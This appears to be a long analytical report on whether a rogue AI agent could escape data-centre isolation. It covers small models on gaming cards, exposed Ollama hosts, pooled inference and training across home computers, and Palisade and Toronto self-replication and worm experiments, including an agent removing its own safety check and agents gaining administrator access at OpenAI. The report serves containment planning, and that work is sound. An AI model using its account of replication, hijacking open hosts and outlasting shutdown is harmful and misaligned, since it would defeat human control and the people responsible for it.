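Newer frontier models have a much larger lead on long software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42% on DeepSWE 1.1. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 68% on DeepSWE and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72%, so the small model failed about twice as often as Sol. The setups may differ here too, but probably not by enough to explain a 30-point gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.8-27B failed 27% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 11%.

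The gap between models seems to depend more on a test's difficulty than on the type of task. GPQA Diamond has become too easy to separate good models, so a two-point difference on it is weak evidence of how far apart they are. Harder tests show wider gaps on both questions and agentic work.

The small models are also improving fastest at agentic work. Between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 1.4 points, while the DeepSWE score rose from 13% to 42%. According to Alibaba Cloud, the earlier model had already beaten Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on every major coding test. Training matters a great deal at this size. On SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repair, Mirai, which publishes compressed models, gives scores of 77.2% for Qwen3.6-27B and 52.0% for the slightly larger Gemma 4 31B. Both run on the same card, so knowing who owns which hardware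 would be little help in judging what agents running on it could do.

Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences in success on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps in 37% of attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time would do so in 13%. Real agents can detect some errors and try again, so the formula exaggerates the decline, but weaker models are also worse at detecting their errors.

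Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.9 on a test called Agents' Last Exam, apparently with credit for partial success, but it passed only 20.4% of the tasks on the first try. Frontier models have the same problem to a lesser degree. On a test of office workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% with partial credit and completed 41.6% of the workflows without a mistake.

How much unreliability limits a rogue agent depends on the consequences of failure. An agent that succeeds in 13% of its attempts needs about eight tries on average. That matters little if it is looking for one badly protected computer among thousands, but much more if a single mistake would alert the people searching for it.

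### Fixed and relative thresholds of danger

People who agree that small models trail the frontier by some months can still disagree about whether this makes isolation futile. Their answer depends on whether they think danger begins at a fixed level of capability or varies with how a model compares with its opponents.

If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the lag only delays when gaming cards can run dangerous models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, scored 161 on Epoch AI's index, a level the frontier first reached in April 2026. With a lag of 12 to 15 months, a model of similar overall ability would fit on a gaming card between about April and July 2027. The estimate doesn't measure hacking ability specifically, and OpenAI's stronger research model carried out most of the July attack, but it gives an idea of how short the delay could be.

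With a relative threshold, the lag is a lasting handicap. The gap in capability is roughly the pace of progress multiplied by the lag, so at 14 points a year, a lag of 12 to 15 months produces a gap of 14 to 18 points, about twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As long as the pace and the lag hold steady, small models can keep improving and remain just as far behind the models that defenders use.

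The case for a fixed threshold is strongest for harms that a better model on the defenders' side doesn't undo. If a model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, the guidance would work regardless of what models hospitals had, and vaccines would still take time to make and distribute. Many computers also run software that nobody updates, so holes that were exploitable last year still are, and an attacker needs only one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that new frontier capabilities were "likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which would complicate regulation.

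Security fixes can help attackers by showing where the hole was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 per release, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders with better models would find more holes, but every fix they published would also give weaker models another clue.

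Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that the most capable models in its hacking tests have consistently been closed ones. But open models are catching up. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the institute puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. Both estimates are for the best open models, most of which are far too large for a gaming card, so a model that fits on one card is probably further behind in hacking too.

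The case for a relative threshold starts with the fact that a rogue agent, to survive and grow, has to get money, accounts and access to computers from people and companies that are trying to stop it. Those defenders can use frontier models months before anything similar runs on a gaming card. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in software vulnerability disclosures after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, a sign that AI was finding these flaws on a large scale. Defenders can also download the small models and run them against their own systems to find the vulnerabilities that an attacker using the same model would find.

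Defenders also have far more hardware. A rogue agent would need two to three million RTX 5090s to match the memory bandwidth of SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. It would also have to coordinate copies of itself over home Internet connections, and each copy would be less capable than the models searching for it.

In computer security, both views can be right, depending on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a frontier model can find a certain security hole today and a gaming-card model will be able to find it in L months. If defenders find the hole now and fix every affected computer within L months, the hole will be closed before the small model can find it. If the fix takes longer, the small model can attack the computers that still lack it, even though the defenders' model is much better. The lag therefore protects a browser that updates itself within weeks, but not a home router whose manufacturer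 has stopped issuing updates.

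## Home and office computers that already run AI models

An agent that fits on one gaming graphics card could run in any home or office with a suitable computer. The best evidence of how many homes and offices already run AI models comes from Internet scans for Ollama, a free program that runs open-weight models on the user's own computer. A scanner can find a copy of Ollama if its owner lets it accept requests from programs anywhere on the Internet.

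### What the scans found

*Silent Brothers* reports on 293 days of Internet scanning by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, and the scanning company Censys. They found 175,108 Ollama hosts (computers that answered) in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of them were in China.

Few of these hosts stayed visible for long. Of all the hosts, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts made up roughly three quarters of all observations. Most had models that a household computer can run. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and 72% of the quantizations were 4-bit. Agents need "tool calling", the ability to write commands for other software, and nearly half of the hosts advertised it.

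In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar scan once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day, and half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Anyone trying to disconnect every visible host on one day would have faced about 16,000 hosts, and about 775 new addresses would have appeared by the next day.

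It is less clear how many of these hosts are in homes. When SentinelLABS sorted them by type of network, 56% were on fixed-access telecom networks, which connect households and businesses. When it sorted the same hosts into broader tiers, only 32% were in the telecom and residential tier, and another 32% were with the biggest cloud companies. SentinelLABS attributes the difference to the difficulty of classifying Internet hosts. The gap probably arises because telecom companies also rent out servers and connect offices and small hosting firms, so a host on a telecom network could be a home computer or a server in the telecom company's own data center. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of the hosts had no label.

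Xu and colleagues found a larger share of hosts in the cloud. Ten cloud and hosting providers had 47% of the total when each address was counted once for every day it was visible. Those ten companies could disconnect nearly half of the visible hosts. The other half is spread over thousands of networks, and only that half fits SentinelLABS's description of the whole collection as "impossible to 'turn off' through centralized action".

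Asking the owners to act would probably achieve little. Xu and colleagues picked five security flaws in Ollama and checked which of the addresses running a vulnerable version had updated by the end of the study. At most 2.9% of them had updated. Many of the other addresses had disappeared, and some of their owners may have updated at a new address. Still, few owners seem to look after these machines closely.

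### What the scans miss and what they exaggerate

The scans miss nearly all private use. By default, Ollama answers only programs on the same computer, and most home routers and office firewalls block outside requests. Xu and colleagues also looked only for Ollama on its usual network port, not for other programs that run models. Far more computers probably run models privately than scans can detect.

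Even a complete count of the home and office computers that already run AI models would be too low for planning a quarantine, because a person or an AI agent could install a model on any other computer with suitable hardware. The number of places that might need disconnecting therefore depends on how many have such hardware.

However, the scans greatly overstate the amount of usable computing. They count addresses, and Internet providers often give a home a new address, so one computer can be counted many times. This also makes home computers look more short-lived than they are. Addresses with residential names made up 8.5% of those Xu and colleagues saw on a single day, but only 1.1% of those they saw on more than 180 days.

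Many of the models are also tiny. The model that Xu and colleagues recorded most often has 135 million parameters, 200 times fewer than Qwen3.8-27B. Other hosts have a larger model but no accelerator to run it quickly, and some are switched off much of the time. SentinelLABS found that home and telecom hosts had more models installed than other hosts but were less often running one. It identified only 5,000 hosts with both high capability and high availability, and these were reachable 87% of the time on average.

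An agent whose data center had been cut off could still use a model on an open host, because many of these hosts accept requests from anyone. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can already use them this way while the owners pay for the electricity. The agent would keep its notes and accounts, but a different and usually much weaker model would make its decisions.

### How much the visible computers add up to

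A rough estimate of the total requires several assumptions, most of which favor the dispersed machines.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts running at once | 23,000 | The whole persistent core, always on |
| Model | 8 billion parameters | The low end of the commonest size |
| Speed of each host | 25 tokens per second | A recent Intel PC |
| Speed of a data-center accelerator | 10,000 tokens per second | The arithmetic limit of an A100 serving many users with a 7-billion-parameter model |
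| Accelerators in a large data center | 1,475,000 | Colossus 2, in H100-equivalents |

The PC's speed comes from *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). In that paper, two PCs running Llama 3.1 8B together produced 44 tokens per second, 1.79 times as many as one PC alone.

On these assumptions, the 23,000 hosts would produce 575,000 tokens per second. About 58 accelerators, which would fill seven or eight servers, could produce the same number. Colossus 2 could produce nearly 15 billion tokens per second, or about 25,000 times as many as the hosts.

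The most doubtful figure is the 10,000 tokens per second, because a real data center runs out of memory for caches before it reaches that limit. If each H100 instead served only one agent, at half its maximum single-user speed, or about 420 tokens per second, the 23,000 hosts would match about 1,400 H100s. That is still only a thousandth of Colossus 2 and less than 2% of Huawei's site in Horinger.

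The same calculation applies to computers that scans can't detect. Every million recent PCs would add 25 million tokens per second. If each accelerator in Colossus 2 served one agent, matching it would take about 25 million of these PCs, a small fraction of the world's personal computers. If the accelerators reached their arithmetic limit, it would take about 590 million, which is a large fraction. A million RTX 5090s would add about 220 million tokens per second at half their maximum throughput, but most gaming cards are slower.

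No one has pooled home computers on this scale. The biggest volunteer project so far was Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives its peak as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Colossus 2 can do about 1,200 times as many, but its figure counts 8-bit operations, and Folding@home's calculations were more precise and therefore harder. Folding@home relied on volunteers, whereas an agent would have to persuade millions of owners or break into their machines.

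Running one agent each, the 23,000 visible hosts could still support 19 times the number of agents that found the message board at OpenAI in July. But the OpenAI agents ran on some of the best models in the world, and agents running on an 8-billion-parameter model would be far less capable.

Old computers can run large models, but they read text slowly, which limits how much they add to the pool. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes running a 35-billion-parameter model on a graphics card from 2011, with much of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. The model wrote about nine tokens per second, which is fast enough to be useful, but it took 37.5 seconds to read a 947-token prompt. Agents have to read constantly, and at that rate one would need more than an hour to read 100,000 tokens.

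### One large model on many small computers

Home computers can share a model that is too big for any of them in the same way as the servers in the five-terabyte example, with each holding a block of layers. The time for one token is roughly:

**Time per token = computing time on all machines + (number of hops × delay per hop) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)**

Each hop, or trip over the network from one machine to the next, adds a delay. These delays add up because the model can't start a token until it has finished the one before. In training, the text already exists, so the machines can process a whole passage in one trip along the chain. Generating text is therefore much more sensitive to network delay than training on it, as Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*.

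*Petals* (2022) was the best-known early attempt to pool volunteers' graphics cards. It ran BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at about one token per second, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026).

In 2023 the team measured how the network affected speed by running BLOOM on three servers. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits per second lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens per second, because the result for one token is a few kilobytes and crosses even a slow connection quickly. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds cut the speed to 1.23 tokens per second, adding 0.21 seconds per token. That is about what the formula predicts, because each token made four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds (one to the first server, two between servers and one back). With twelve smaller servers,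 the same delay more than halved the speed.

In the most realistic test, 14 computers in homes and university labs across Europe and North America together ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second. Qwen3.8-27B uses an average of about 110,000 tokens per task on the Artificial Analysis index, which would take 37 hours at that speed.

Today's large models would run into the same problem. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 takes up 610 gigabytes, so it would need at least 20 RTX 5090s. If each card were in a different home, with a delay of 50 milliseconds between homes, the network alone would add about a second to every token. If the homes were close enough for a delay of 10 milliseconds, it would add a fifth of a second. A five-terabyte model would need at least 157 cards, and at 50 milliseconds per hop the network would add nearly eight seconds to every token.

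Splitting such a model by experts instead of layers increases the delay, because every layer then needs a round trip to whichever machines hold the chosen experts. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model of DNA sequences, with a round-trip delay of 40 milliseconds. A token took 0.15 seconds when two machines split the layers and 1.07 seconds when they split the experts.

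### How far engineers have reduced the delay

One remedy is to use fewer machines. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that puts as many of a model's layers as it can on each graphics card, because an extra hop usually adds more time than sharing the computation saves. This favors people with a few good cards over people with many weak ones.

Speculative decoding also reduces network delay. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass through the chain of computers. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) calculates that checking *k* tokens together removes (*k* − 1)/*k* of the network delay. For four tokens, that is three quarters if all the predictions are right.

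*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that guessing can also reduce performance. The paper's system, BloomBee, usually handled 32 requests at once, so guessing multiplied an already large amount of data. It performed best without guessing on every connection tested at 500 megabits per second or slower. Speculative decoding therefore helps most when one agent needs a quick answer, and least when many agents share a slow connection.

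BloomBee increases total output over slow connections by compressing the data and by working on some requests while others are in transit. This doesn't make individual replies fast, and Chen and colleagues intend the system for work that can wait.

| Work | Model | Machines | Connection | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 mixed computers on two continents | 100–1,000 megabits/s | 0.83 tokens/s for one user |
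| Tong and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 7 gaming cards in separate data centers | 10 ms delay | Up to about 0.4 requests/s in total |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-30B | 3 RTX 5090s | 20 megabits/s | 67 tokens/s in total, about 2 per request |

The two recent results are for models that would fit on one RTX 5090 at 4-bit precision. For models of that size, running a separate copy on each card would work better than pooling cards over the Internet. Pooling makes sense only for models too big for one machine, and those models need the most hops between machines.

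Larger models run across multiple computers when speed matters less. McKelvey (2026) describes Mesh LLM, a public project that offers models of up to 235 billion parameters and can split the largest across several people's machines. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* reports that over 1,250 contributed accelerators, from gaming cards to H200s, produced four million worked solutions for use in training. Some of the models were as large as DeepSeek-R1, which has several hundred billion parameters. The software grouped machines of similar speed and location to reduce delays.

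Home computers also switch off without warning. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a record of everything it has sent to each stage, so that a replacement can rebuild the lost working memory. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller BLOOM model by making 1% of transmissions fail. A system that started over after each failure slowed from 17 tokens per second to 0.18 on short texts, while theirs slowed from 11.4 to 3.4. Disconnecting computers one at a time would therefore slow such a network but not stop it until every copy of one block of layers was gone.

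The network delay nearly vanishes when the machines are in the same room. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes running Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's previous flagship, on four desktop computers wired together. This is a bigger problem for isolation than pooling computers over the Internet, because any office could hold four such desktops. If someone cut the office's Internet connection, an agent on them would keep running, though it would lose contact with the outside world.

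### Training over the Internet

A dispersed agent would be more dangerous if it could also improve itself. Training suits the Internet better than inference in that it needs far fewer network trips per token, but it has to move much more data. The machines must regularly combine their updates to the model, which are about as large as the model itself. Epoch AI calculated that training a 671-billion-parameter model by the ordinary method over home connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

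Researchers have greatly reduced the traffic by having each machine train alone for hundreds of steps before sending a compressed version of only the most important changes. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary Internet connections, with anyone free to join. The model did about as well as older models of similar size trained in single clusters.

Covenant's method requires each participant to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the model into seven stages, and each participant held one. In 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the run was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s.

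Judging by the speed and efficiency that Avraham and colleagues report, the 330 machines together did only as much work as about 25 H100s, or three ordinary AI servers. At that rate, a training run like Mistral Large 4's would take about 60 years.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the Internet had used a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Their computation was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that the trends would continue. Based on Folding@home and spending on Bitcoin mining, it thought the networks used for these runs could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and it did not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

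An agent could benefit from training a successor even if it fell short of the frontier. Distilling a 27-billion-parameter successor from 800,000 examples takes about 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations. A network like Agora's could do that in less than a day if it were as efficient with a model that size as with the smaller one it trained. A better model would have to generate the examples, and Prime Intellect's contributors have already produced five times as many. People have thus done both parts of distillation, generating examples and training a model, on pooled computers, though in separate projects and with the owners' cooperation.

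Training in hundreds of homes would weaken controls that rely on large, visible data centers, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. It would also make evidence harder to collect, because seizing one participant's computer in a project like Agora would yield only one stage of the model.

Agora had one central component, a gatekeeper program that admitted new machines and assigned them to stages. Without it, the run would have shrunk, because about 15 machines dropped out every day and no new ones could have replaced them. But Avraham and colleagues note that the gatekeeper exists to coordinate strangers who have no reason to trust one another. Someone who controlled all the machines could train without it.

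## Two laboratory tests of models that copy themselves

Scattered computers are useful to a rogue agent only if it can get onto them and start a working model there. In 2026, two research groups tested whether AI models can do this without human help. They could, but the researchers had planted a weakness in every target machine. The models also ran on accelerators with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, two and a half times as much as the best gaming card.

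### Palisade Research's copying test

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports more than 1,000 runs by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. In each run, an agent on one machine had to take control of another machine, copy a model's weights and an agent program onto it, and start the model. A run counted as a success only if the copied model answered requests. The table shows the results for open-weight models making a first copy.

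| Model | Accelerators | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 runs | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 runs | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 runs | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | 0 of 25 runs | 0% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused the task, as Qwen3.6-27B did in 11 of 59.

Because Qwen3.6-27B was tested in only 48 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%. The agent failed to take control of the target in 20 runs, and in another 11 it copied the weights but could not get the model running. It rarely failed at moving the weights. The two 35-billion-parameter models ran on the same hardware, but only the newer one ever succeeded.

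Palisade also tested commercial models, which had no access to their own weights and had to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. A rogue frontier model could therefore leave a smaller model running on machines too small to hold the frontier model.

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B made a chain of three copies on rented machines. It started on an A100 in Canada, spread to A100s in the United States and Finland, and then reached an H100 in India. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

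The chain shows that repeated copying is possible, not that it is typical. If each copy had a one-in-three chance of making the next, only about one attempt in 27 would produce three copies in a row. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, even though each stage started from a working copy.

### The University of Toronto's worm

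A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm that uses a language model to decide what to do. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) to stand in for a company's servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and printers. They released the worm on this network 15 times and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it got copies of itself running on 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

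Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having an accelerator. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that needed a whole accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory. On the other 28 machines, a copy of the worm was only an agent program that sent its requests to a model running elsewhere. The worm could therefore spread to a camera that could not run a language model. The camera gave it another place to attack from but no extra computing power.

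In the main runs, even the five machines designated as accelerator hosts in each network had no accelerators of their own. Equipping 15 networks at once would have taken 75 accelerators, and the researchers had 30 (20 RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards and 10 A100s). These were outside the networks, and all the networks shared them. When the worm took over a designated host, it started extra copies of itself but gained no computing power.

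Guan and colleagues tested that missing step separately. They attached real accelerators to the five machines and started the agent with control of those machines already in place. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), the agent got the model running on the new machine and started a copy of the worm that could use it. Ordinary copies, which relied on a model running elsewhere, succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts on the same machines. Setting up a model is harder than spreading the agent program alone, but the agent still managed it in most attempts.

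No run combined the two parts, so the worm never had to keep itself going for a week on accelerators it had captured, and the evidence that it could is indirect. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single accelerator might spread more slowly than theirs did.

### How the tests differed from the real Internet

Palisade's targets each had one simple weakness and no defenses, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a big enough accelerator. Air and colleagues say few servers on the open Internet have one, and they expect the search to be the main bottleneck, though they did not test it.

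The Toronto network was also an easy target. Every machine had at least one known weakness, ran no software to detect or block attacks, and could reach every other machine. On their project page, Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts that cannot communicate freely, would substantially limit the worm's reach.

According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to spread this way. This objection is good for frontier models but weaker for a model with 27 billion parameters, which takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits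 per parameter and about 15 at 4 bits. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, so a cap on the data leaving that machine would not have stopped the transfer.

Both groups told their agents to spread, so the results show that the models can copy themselves, not that they would try to without being told. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. The models in both tests are already out of date. Newer models would probably succeed more often, since Qwen3.6-27B's successor runs on the same hardware and is much better at long software tasks.

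### How quickly defenders would have to respond

Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes for each successful copy. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half its network, an average of roughly seven hours per machine. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model requests that each target required. Also, only 44% of attempts gave the worm full control of a machine.

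The Toronto worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas an unchecked worm might be expected to double repeatedly. The shared accelerators may be part of the reason. Each network could use about two, enough for around ten requests at once, no matter how many copies were running. If the copies were waiting for the same model, adding more would have done little to speed up the spread.

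Self-contained copies like Palisade's would not have this limit, since each has its own model and accelerator. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator from Palisade that extrapolates the test results to the real world. Such extrapolations depend heavily on the supply of targets. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become 4,096 in twelve hours and nearly 17 million in a day. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center accelerators in four years, so the copies would occupy nearly all of them in about a day. A real outbreak would stall much earlier because most of those machines would be out of reach or well protected.

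A more useful calculation is how long a copy can survive before the outbreak starts to grow:

**New copies per copy = hours before removal × attempts per hour × success rate**

If this number is below one, defenders are removing copies faster than the agents can make them. At one attempt per hour and a one-in-three success rate, defenders would have to remove each copy within three hours on average. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would allow each copy to make 80 more if there were enough targets. Even the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to act on its alert in July would have allowed nearly two. Defenders would have less time against newer models with higher success rates, and more time if the targets were harder to break into.

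The calculation changes when machines differ in how easily they infect one another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two classes of compromised systems. Within either class, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, so the outbreak would die out if the classes were separate. But the classes also infect each other, which raises the combined figure to 1.09 and makes the outbreak grow. Isolation, along with measures that stop infections from persisting, lowers it to 0.38. In a case like this, defenders could end the outbreak by cutting the connections between the two classes, without cleaning every machine first.

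### Would removing the accelerator hosts stop the worm?

Guan and colleagues argue that their worm has no single point of failure. They say that if defenders disable "any subset" of the infected machines, the other copies keep running, redirect their requests to the remaining accelerator hosts and can reinfect the cleaned machines.

That claim is too strong if the subset includes every accelerator host, because the remaining copies would have no model to query. The main runs did not test it either. In those runs, each copy sent its requests to the copy that had created it, which relayed them back up the chain to the first infected machine, and that machine forwarded them to the shared accelerators. Disconnecting the first machine would have left every copy in the network without a model.

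The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from a run that they left out of the main results, in which they had mistakenly packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the passwords and spread unusually fast. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, and it spread through the network again. This shows that a partial cleanup can fail while the model is still available. It does not show what would have happened if the researchers had cut off the accelerators, and the passwords made the second outbreak much easier.

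A good first step for a company under attack is to disconnect its accelerator hosts. Most companies could list their machines with large accelerators far more quickly than they could work out which of their computers were infected. In a network like Toronto's, staff could disconnect all five accelerator hosts at once without checking them first, but they would lose whatever legitimate AI work those machines were doing.

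Staff would also have to cut the network's outside connections, because the model could be running somewhere else. The Toronto scenario assumes that the worm begins by using accelerators it has already captured outside the company. The researchers kept the worm from using any commercial AI accounts or cloud computing it might have found on infected machines, but criminals would have no reason to impose that limit.

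Cutting the outside connection works best early. If the worm took over machines in random order, the first accelerator host it reached, out of five, would be about its sixth machine on average. At the pace of the Toronto test, that would take less than two days. Until then, cutting the company's Internet connection would leave every copy inside without a model. Once the worm had a model running inside the network, staff would also have to disconnect the accelerator hosts, and any copies left on other machines could resume if someone reconnected those hosts too soon.

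The worm never left the researchers' isolated test network. They had put the firewall and other controls in the software that ran the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. This mattered because the worm sometimes edited its own code and in several cases removed a safety check. Defenders should therefore cut an infected machine's connection from outside, for example at a network switch, rather than rely on software running on the machine itself.

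### Would cutting off large data centers have reached these machines?

Isolating large data centers would probably not have stopped the chain in Palisade's test. Its four machines came from three cloud companies, none of them among the five that own most of the world's AI hardware, though Air and colleagues do not say which buildings the machines were in. An A100 rents for $1 or $2 an hour, and a company can offer one from a site far smaller than 100 megawatts. The rental companies could easily have switched off the machines, but each would first have had to learn that a customer's machine was infected. The chain also crossed four countries in under three hours, leaving governments very little time to coordinate.

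In the Toronto scenario, the accelerators that matter most belong to the company under attack. Shutting down Colossus 2 would not affect a worm running on that company's servers. The company's own network staff would be best placed to stop it, and at the pace of the test they would have had days to do it.

Large data centers would still matter if a worm got into them. Cutting off the sites that Epoch AI tracks would remove roughly half of the capacity a worm could capture. But those sites are probably better protected than most, so a worm that looks for easy targets would tend to end up elsewhere.

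### From workstation cards to home computers

Neither group ran its models on a home computer. Air and colleagues argue that the result is "within reach of consumer hardware" because Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for an RTX 5090. The model fits at 4 bits per parameter, but Palisade did not measure how often a model compressed to fit the card's 32 gigabytes of memory would succeed. Uploading the 4-bit weights from a home connection at 60 megabits per second would take about half an hour.

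The worm could also rely less on accelerator hosts by running on ordinary processors. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which made working copies in 13% of Palisade's runs, reads only about 1.6 gigabytes of weights per token when they are stored at 4 bits each. An office computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold the model and generate up to about 30 tokens per second, though it would still be slow at reading long texts.

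In October, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto much weaker devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). It expected them to spread slowly, with "no centralized point to shut off". Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. GLM-5.2 needs a server because it takes up about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits. The warning about ovens and TV boxes is a forecast about smaller models, which Anthropic thought might replicate on their own by the end of 2026. It expected small models able to carry their own weights to follow soon afterward.

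## Plans for shutting AI down, from one data center to the whole Internet

If an agent starts copying itself to other machines, people have to decide how much to switch off, how to do it, and who may give the order. Existing plans range from stopping one job in one data center to disrupting the whole Internet. The milder steps are fast and affordable, but they help only while the agent is in a few known places. The most drastic steps could harm billions of people and might not stop the agent.

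### Three ways to isolate a site

An operator can disconnect a data center from the network, cut its power or stop its accelerators. The speeds in this table are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's 35 seconds.

| Means | Speed | Reversibility | Side effects | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the network | Minutes, if staff know every link | Easy, since the machines keep running | Every online service at the site goes down | The operator, or the telecom companies that supply the links |
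| Cutting the power | Seconds for the grid supply, longer for batteries and generators | Slow, because staff must restart and check the equipment | Everything in the building stops, including the cooling | The operator (the electricity company controls only the grid supply) |
| Stopping the accelerators | Up to 35 seconds for a research job at OpenAI | Easy | Only the chosen jobs or machines stop | Whoever runs the software, usually the AI developer or a cloud company |

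Stopping the accelerators causes the least collateral damage, but it usually relies on software that the agent may have tampered with. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July. In September, the company's automatic shutdown failed on a run that, as far as is known, nobody had sabotaged. Unplugging a cable or opening a circuit breaker by hand avoids relying on software.

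Disconnecting the network keeps the model's weights from leaving the building, the one outcome that nobody can reverse. It also preserves the evidence in the machines' memory and cuts off agent programs elsewhere from their model. However, the agent inside keeps running and can resume its work if someone reconnects the site too early. A large site may have several links from different telecom companies, and missing one would leave the site connected.

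A government could order the local utility to cut a data center's power, but large AI data centers usually have their own generators, so the accelerators might keep running. Losing power does wipe the agent's working memory, but the weights stay on disk and can be loaded again when the power returns.

For most sites, it makes sense to cut the network first, then stop the accelerators, and cut power only to machines that don't respond. Whether the disruption is acceptable depends mainly on who else uses the building. Shutting down a cluster that one company uses for research delays that company's work, while shutting down a cloud region could disrupt hospitals, banks and shops that have nothing to do with the agent. In a shared building, it may be better to stop the suspicious jobs first, even though the agent might notice.

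### Who could order a shutdown

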